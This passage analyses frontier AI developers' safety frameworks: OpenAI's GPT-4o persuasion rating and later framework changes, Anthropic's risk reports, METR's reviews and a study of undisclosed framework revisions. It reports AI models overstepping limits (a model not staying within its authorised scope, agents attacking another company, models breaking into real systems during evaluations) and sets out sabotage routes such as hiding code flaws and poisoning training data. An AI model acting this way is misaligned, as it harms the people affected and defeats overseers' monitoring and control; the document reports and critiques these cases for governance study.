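GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the immediate effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the immediate effect of human clips. A week later, most of the effect was gone for both GPT-4o and humans. The effect of human conversations lasted best, but only a fifth of it remained.

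OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and found that its text "marginally" crossed into medium. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended classifying the model before safeguards as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other category. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, so the marginal text result made GPT-4o medium risk overall. The label did not affect the release, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release both low-risk and medium-risk models.

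### From evidence to label

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026), an independent scholar, proposes checking a label like this one by asking what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, whether safeguards were in place, which rule turned the result into a label and what uncertainty remains. By these criteria, the GPT-4o card is relatively strong because readers can reconstruct each step. But the word "medium" is likely to spread further than the conditions attached to it, and people who see only the label may think GPT-4o is more persuasive than human writers, which the overall result does not support.

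The card supports most of this reading. However, Samadi explains the score using the categories of OpenAI's 2025 framework, although OpenAI assigned the score under its 2023 framework. The discussion of GPT-4o also omits that the borderline medium rating applied before safeguards, a detail the method is supposed to check. Readers cannot fully reconstruct the rule that produced the label, because OpenAI does not give the values of its registered thresholds in its account of the test.

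OpenAI's 2023 framework implies two different tests for a medium persuasion rating. Its definition requires a model to be comparable to typical human content, but its illustrative scorecard supports a medium rating with results in which the model is significantly more persuasive than humans. The GPT-4o ratings look closer to the stricter test, since voice was less persuasive than humans and scored low, while text beat the professionals a few times and scored medium. Under the definition, someone could reasonably call voice's 78% of a human's effect comparable and rate it medium too. Deciding how close counts as comparable is a value choice, because it depends on whether one would rather raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

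The choice also depends on how much weight cost gets, which was OpenAI's original concern. If effects added up, a campaign would need about 1.5 GPT-4o conversations to match one human conversation. The AI would then be more cost-effective if each of its conversations cost less than 65% as much as a human one, even though the voice model was less persuasive.

OpenAI made other value choices when it designed the test. Its 2023 framework had sketched tests of whether a model could increase charitable donations, trick employees into giving up their login details or talk staff into running code with a hidden flaw. The card's persuasion results cover only politics, so they show little about the risk to victims of fraud. OpenAI also compared the model with professional writers, although its scale refers to typical human content, and a comparison with better writers makes a model look less persuasive.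 How much the one-week follow-up matters depends on the harm, because an effect that fades in days could still change how someone votes the next day, even if it does little to their lasting beliefs.

Finally, three wins out of twelve is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not specify what counts as a win. If a win just means a higher score, two equally good persuaders would each win about six, so three would suggest that GPT-4o was slightly worse. If a win means a statistically significant difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each comparison, three or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of studies (assuming the comparisons are independent). OpenAI also had to decide whether a few strong results should count for more than an unremarkable average. Giving them more weight is the cautious choice, and the medium label may reflect it.

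### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped the low and medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. A model at the High level now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

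1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it from following.

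OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but it did not say which ones persuasion fails. The risk seems measurable, since OpenAI had measured it, and new, since cheap automated conversation on a mass scale was not available in 2021. Persuasion most likely fails on severity, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. In 2023, OpenAI had justified the High level by the danger to "elections and democratic outcomes". The 2025 definition of severe harm is based on casualties and financial damage, so damage to democracy no longer qualifies in its own right.

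OpenAI cited no new finding that persuasion had become less dangerous. It acknowledged "choosing to set a high bar" for severity so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve. That is a defensible reason for a short list, since a company that tracks every possible harm might do it badly. But deciding which harms are serious enough to track is a value choice, and a list of criteria makes it look more like a classification exercise.

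OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need a response from society as a whole. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says it would deal with persuasion through other measures, including the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may do more than a score did, because they address what people do with a model. But none of them requires OpenAI to hold back a model that proves too persuasive. Under the 2023 rules, a High persuasion score after safeguards would have blocked release.

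Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give less priority to risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

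The best defence came from an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is hard to test before release and much vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn add that persuasiveness is not harmful in itself, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A high persuasion score could come from the same ability that makes a model good at correcting false beliefs.

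That argument doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't at least keep persuasion in the framework as a subject for further work. The company created Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not made a Research Category too. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the original framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked.

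The revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions reduce the risk that companies will use each other's conduct to excuse their own, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

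### What newer evidence about persuasion can settle

The case for tracking persuasion became stronger in June 2026, when *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

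The evidence suggested that the AI's advantage came from how quickly it can supply large amounts of information. When the researchers limited the AI to human response speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test, at least for text conversations. They also support treating the risk as net new, because a campaign could not have bought expert-level conversation for everyone in 2021. On the 2023 scale, an AI that beats champion debaters is clearly above the typical human content that defined Medium. It is less clear whether it would count as High, because the experiments measured what happened once people were in a conversation, and someone who changes a whole country must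 also get millions of people to listen.

The finding alone cannot settle whether the persuasion category should return. It does not show that persuasion would cause the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI defines as severe harm, so someone who accepts that definition could accept every result and still leave persuasion out. Someone who thinks a manipulated election is severe enough would want the category back, and might have wanted that before the study. The two disagree about how much democratic harm matters. More experiments could narrow the disagreement by showing how often persuasion changes election results, but they couldn't show how bad a changed result is compared with a death.

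If speed and volume give AI its persuasive advantage, a company could reduce it by making its models reply more slowly or briefly on political subjects. That would also make them less useful to a voter who wanted a quick and thorough answer. Experiments could estimate the size of both effects, but someone would still have to decide whether the protection against persuasion was worth the loss of usefulness.

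### How OpenAI talks about ethics and safety

The discussion of democratic harm may be missing because OpenAI rarely presents its work in moral terms. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how the company used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 academic or technical publications that mentioned ethics. They counted terms under 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases into themes, and read the passages about ethics.

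Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the web articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. Ethics was more common in the publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers reviewed. Two of the three publications that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

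Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant "ethics washing", which means using the language of ethics to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints. The term is an odd fit for a company that almost never mentions ethics. They argue more convincingly that treating moral questions as "safety" questions made technical and compliance staff look like the right people to answer them.

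Word counts are limited evidence for that point. The researchers found that use of "policy" peaked in 2017 because OpenAI was writing about reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An article can also weigh competing interests without using the word "ethics", or use the word without weighing any interests. The study doesn't compare OpenAI with other companies, so it can't show whether OpenAI is unusual. The persuasion decision is more direct evidence of technical framing, because it shows OpenAI using a definition of harm in place of an argument about what matters.

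### Later models and the decision to hold one back

The GPT-4o label could not have affected the release as long as it stayed at medium or below. This is consistent with a sceptic's suspicion that evaluations only justify releases that executives have already decided on, though OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are harder to explain that way.

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to treat its coding model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This meant applying the safeguards for that level without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. In Rudner's terms, OpenAI treated a false alarm as the smaller mistake, and by calling the label a precaution, it let readers know it had made that choice.

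OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got a higher rating. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, the company began releasing Astra to selected customers. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

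The top label therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and let the company judge when it had done so.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the sceptic's view that evaluations only ever justify decisions already made. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI gave up a public release planned for October because of internal tests of alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

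Other pressures may have contributed. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so OpenAI had good reason to fear another public failure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release a year earlier. Even so, the decision shows that an evaluation can help stop a release that executives had planned.

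Both Astra decisions concerned dangers that OpenAI's framework still covered. The company tracked cybersecurity, and its 2025 rules also called for safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions. But under those rules, no persuasion score could have triggered a delay. An evaluation can restrain a company only if the company has decided to look for the harm in question and act on the results.

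### Disclosure and challenge at OpenAI

When OpenAI labelled a model's persuasion risk, it made value choices about which harms to test, whom to compare the model with and how persuasive was too persuasive. When it removed the category, it also made a value choice about whether damage to democracy counts as severe harm.

OpenAI published its scale, admitted that the levels were speculative and described the text result as marginal. It also announced that it was removing the persuasion category and gave reasons, which developers have not always done when they changed their frameworks. But it did not give the thresholds it had registered for the GPT-4o test or explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so critics have to guess which part of the decision to dispute.

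Outsiders have few effective ways to challenge these choices. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group, made the final decisions and could act without the group's participation, although the board could overrule the leadership. Leadership still makes the final decisions under the 2025 version, with oversight from a board committee. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, and OpenAI may ask outside experts to test a model or its safeguards. OpenAI also draws on feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government when deciding which risks to track. But the framework includes no procedure for members of the public to propose restoring a category, and does not require OpenAI to answer such proposals.

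## Anthropic's risk reports and the judgement of remaining risk

OpenAI summarises its judgement of a model as a level such as High. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on similar levels until 2026. It now publishes long arguments about how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Readers can dispute an argument more easily than a label, but Anthropic also decides whether its own argument is good enough.

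### The policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move up to the matching level. ASL-3, for example, includes real-time filters that stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and controls against theft of the model.

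In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided which levels were acceptable, but the commitment did not depend on what its competitors did.

The thresholds became harder to apply as the models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted in its public log of policy changes that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

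### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, if a model could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses. Its stricter recommendation to the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that the model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its work but does not commit to following them on its own.

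The new policy also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself against, though the company does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also produce a Risk Report covering all of its public models and some internal ones. In it, the company must describe the dangers, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

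Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. In its view, if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

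The argument depends partly on how much more dangerous other companies would become if Anthropic paused, which version 3.0 does not estimate. Suppose that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and everyone else's add 4. A pause would cut the total from 5 to 4 if the other companies' share stayed the same, and would raise the total only if their share grew by more than 1 point. The argument also assumes that a rival's carelessness changes what a company may release, which is a value choice. Someone who holds a company responsible mainly for the harm its own products do would disagree.

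Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already show that this risk is contained, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in that case.

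Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. That is a good argument about what Anthropic should promise from now on, but it does little for people who had already acted on the old promise.

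### The reasoning of the first Risk Report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. The section on sabotage is the longest.

1. **The threat.** An AI model that an organisation uses heavily could tamper with its code, research or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.
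2. **The evidence.** Anthropic concentrates on Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It argues that past models give little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its tests found no coherent ones. It also argues that the model was not capable enough to undermine those tests, and was limited at hidden reasoning and long software tasks.
3. **The safeguards.** Anthropic monitors how its staff use the model and has security controls.
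4. **The remaining risk.** Anthropic considers eight routes to harm, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and distorting decisions inside a government. It rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".
5. **The weighing.** Anthropic rates the other threats "very low" or "low" and concludes that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

Most of the early steps are estimates that further tests could improve, but they include some value choices, such as treating a 50% increase in the likelihood of catastrophe as a priority. Anthropic also guards against one abuse Ziosi and colleagues described, in which each company excuses itself by pointing at the others. It assesses both the risk its models add to everyone else's and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

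The final weighing of risks against benefits is much less detailed. The benefit Anthropic cites in its summary is that continuing keeps it in a position to do useful things, such as putting AI to especially beneficial uses, making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. So it weighs a risk to everybody largely against the value of its own place at the frontier. That value may be real, if Anthropic's presence does make other companies more careful. But a reader who thinks its presence mostly speeds up the race could accept every test result and still reject the conclusion.

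The analysis of sabotage takes up about 45 pages and the discussion of benefits four. The final determination shares one page with the next section and the start of the appendices. Anthropic's summary gives no probability for "very low" or "low", so one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, with no way to discover that they disagree.

Under version 3.0, staff experts draft the report and other staff review it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and what to release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

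### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage. Its most critical findings concern the five pages on automated research in the February report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too good for most of its older tests.

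The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

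Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not those whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to the original version of METR's review (2026).

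METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress dangerously.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic was probably right, but its published argument could not have justified the release.

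The review's visible effect was modest. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey, and updated its review on that assumption. In March, METR had reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, and METR also expected Anthropic to bring the public text closer to the revised draft METR had seen. By the time the review of the February report came out in May, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months.

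Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it let METR disclose that the review was under way and removed nothing from it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. The missing survey answer became known because Anthropic mentioned it in private correspondence. Someone with only the public documents could have learned that five employees had first answered differently, but not that one of them never gave the answer Anthropic reported.

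### Mythos 5 and the weapons threshold

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier. The table compares the February wording with the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

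| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" to make and use such weapons | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Scale of possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
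| Point of comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is harder to meet in that it requires replacing a world-leading specialist rather than helping a team, but easier in that the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

An invented example shows the effect of the change in the first row. Suppose 20 teams are trying to build a weapon. Each has a 1% chance of success alone, a 10% chance with a leading specialist and a 4% chance with the model. The model raises the expected number of teams that succeed from 0.2 to 0.8, which is surely significant help. But it has not replaced the specialist, so it stays below the new threshold. Experiments could in principle show whether the chance with the model is 4% or 9%, but not that a company should wait until it is close to 10% before acting.

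The new wording is easier to test, because "significantly" has no natural cut-off, whereas testers can ask whether a team would still need to recruit a specialist. A baseline fixed in 2023 also prevents the gradual drift that occurs when a developer compares each model with the one before. However, Anthropic explained the revision in its log only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". That explanation makes the change sound like a technical correction, but Anthropic was also deciding how much help, short of a specialist's, it would tolerate from a model below the threshold.

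Under the February wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to describe Mythos 5 as it did and still answer no. It could still have done so if the uplift concerned only weapons that would do no more harm than past catastrophes. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Anthropic changed the rule to fit the model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when doing so looks pointless, because staff rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions.

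Crossing the threshold would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5. Its plan for that case was to use existing protections more widely and advise policymakers. But its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether the company met its stricter recommendation to the industry, which probably includes security strong enough to stop well-funded thieves. Anthropic published both the finding of significant uplift and the judgement that the threshold was not crossed, so readers can see how they differ. But readers have to compare two versions of the policy to find the value choice.

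### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change therefore came before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and did not result from tests of that model.

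Mowshowitz sets out the argument behind the rating. Anthropic holds that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that the misalignment it knows about does little catastrophic harm. It thinks severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular situations, but expects its safeguards to catch most of the resulting harm. Anthropic reached a rating of "very low" from these claims, then chose "low" because it had become less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

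This looks like Rudner's point in practice, since Anthropic apparently decided that understating the risk would be worse than overstating it. A follower of Jeffrey could instead describe it as a revised probability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the risk rises to about 1 in 900, even though nobody has found a new dangerous goal in any model.

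Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during evaluations, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. This weakens any claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

Without numbers, readers cannot tell how much of the change reflects a new estimate and how much reflects extra caution. But Anthropic separated the two better here than it did with the weapons threshold, because it stated what its arguments supported and that it had gone further. The Next Web reports that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The new rating had no automatic consequence, however. Anthropic had passed its own cost-benefit test in February because it found that each risk was "low", so the same reasoning would still allow it to continue.

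### An argument compared with a score

Samadi contrasts OpenAI's scorecards with Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to make a case. In his later article *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026), he argues that Anthropic still relies on subjective judgement but documents it through reports, approvals and outside comment. METR's review supports him, because METR identified the survey and the missing step by examining the written argument, which it could not have done from a bare "very low".

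Written reports can also reveal a company's mistakes. In August, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, producing about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the human side of these exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

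Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that similar problems elsewhere were more likely than it had previously believed. It raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but said he had been wrong because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things when it did not have to.

The same episode shows that readers can check little of what is in a risk report. The February report's detailed argument about weapons overlooked the feedback platforms, and no outsider could have found the omission by reading it. The August report is 186 pages long, so few people will read it, and it lacks some of the most relevant material.

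Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft risk report. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic was unusually candid in publishing these criticisms and calling them fair, but it did not fully address them before publication, and its own model is not an independent reviewer.

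Anthropic accepts the underlying problem. In version 3.0, it says that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate. Until then, the company selects the evidence, writes the argument, words the rating and decides whether the argument succeeds.

### Who can challenge the judgement

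Anthropic acknowledges more openly than most developers that it is making a value choice, since its policy requires it to explain whether benefits justify the risks, but it says less about how it weighs the benefits against the risks. People who disagree with the result have few ways to change it.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, around the time it goes to the board and the Trust. METR's review of the February report was voluntary, because Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below the relevant level. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, but it did not do so for the August report. That report covered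 Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, which may improve their access.

Employees are better placed because regular staff can read the unredacted reports and anonymously report suspected breaches of Anthropic's policy. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. But this process covers breaches of the policy, and an employee who thinks the policy itself tolerates too much risk has no comparable procedure.

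Elected politicians have received only partial answers. After the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations, US congressman Greg Casar led a request to Anthropic for information. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered. These include whether anyone had warned it of the danger beforehand, and whether, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it could now affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

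## Undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks

Readers could find the value choice in Anthropic's new weapons threshold only by comparing two versions of its policy. Few people do that, and most learn about a revision from the developer's own account, such as a blog post or a changelog (a list of changes). If that account leaves out a change, the company can loosen a public promise without having to defend the decision.

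Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared successive frameworks from Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They cautioned that a company may tighten internal practice while simplifying its public text, or drop a promise because it was badly calibrated. Without a changelog, outsiders can hardly tell either case from a company lowering its safety standards.

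The Midas Project, a nonprofit, has monitored companies' safety policies for unannounced edits since 2024. Its Watchtower covers sixteen companies and catches individual edits, but it does not measure how common they are. Zhu (2026) tried to measure this in *Silent Revision*.

### How the study works

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found. The collection holds 43 framework files and whatever the companies published about their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version, and the study traces twelve of their revisions.

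The unit of analysis is a commitment, which is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu classified each materially changed commitment as strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a non-binding list of recommendations, and each new commitment as added.

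Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed, the change is partly announced. If the account mentions neither, the change is silent.

Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number of partly announced ones. The silent revision rate has two forms:

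strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Suppose a company makes ten material changes to its safety framework. It announces five, partly announces two and leaves out three. The strict rate of nondisclosure, which includes the partly announced changes, is (3 + 2) / 10, or 50%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 3 / 10, or 30%.

### What the companies left out

The twelve comparisons yielded 710 commitment instances. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so no rate of undisclosed changes was calculated for them. In the other eight comparisons, 64% of the 392 material changes were undisclosed on the strict reading (95% interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one.

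| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
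| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts were not reliably more complete. Anthropic described version 3.0 of its framework in more than 14,000 words, while DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 of its own and had a lower rate of undisclosed changes.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. On the strict reading, these accounts did not mention 70% of the weakenings, removals and relocations in those revisions, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

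One weakening is in DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, and gave double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". DeepMind announced the revision in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) and described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu draws attention to the missing number, but the missing "can" may matter more, because a model now crosses the threshold only after it has been used to speed up research, which is too late for a warning.

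In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its releases. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item changelog omits this change. xAI, unlike most developers, had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It required its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In June 2026, xAI replaced this limit with general language about acceptance criteria, without explanation.

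Companies sometimes clearly disclose changes that weaken their safety frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and Meta's changelog shows the two rules side by side.

### How far to trust the figures

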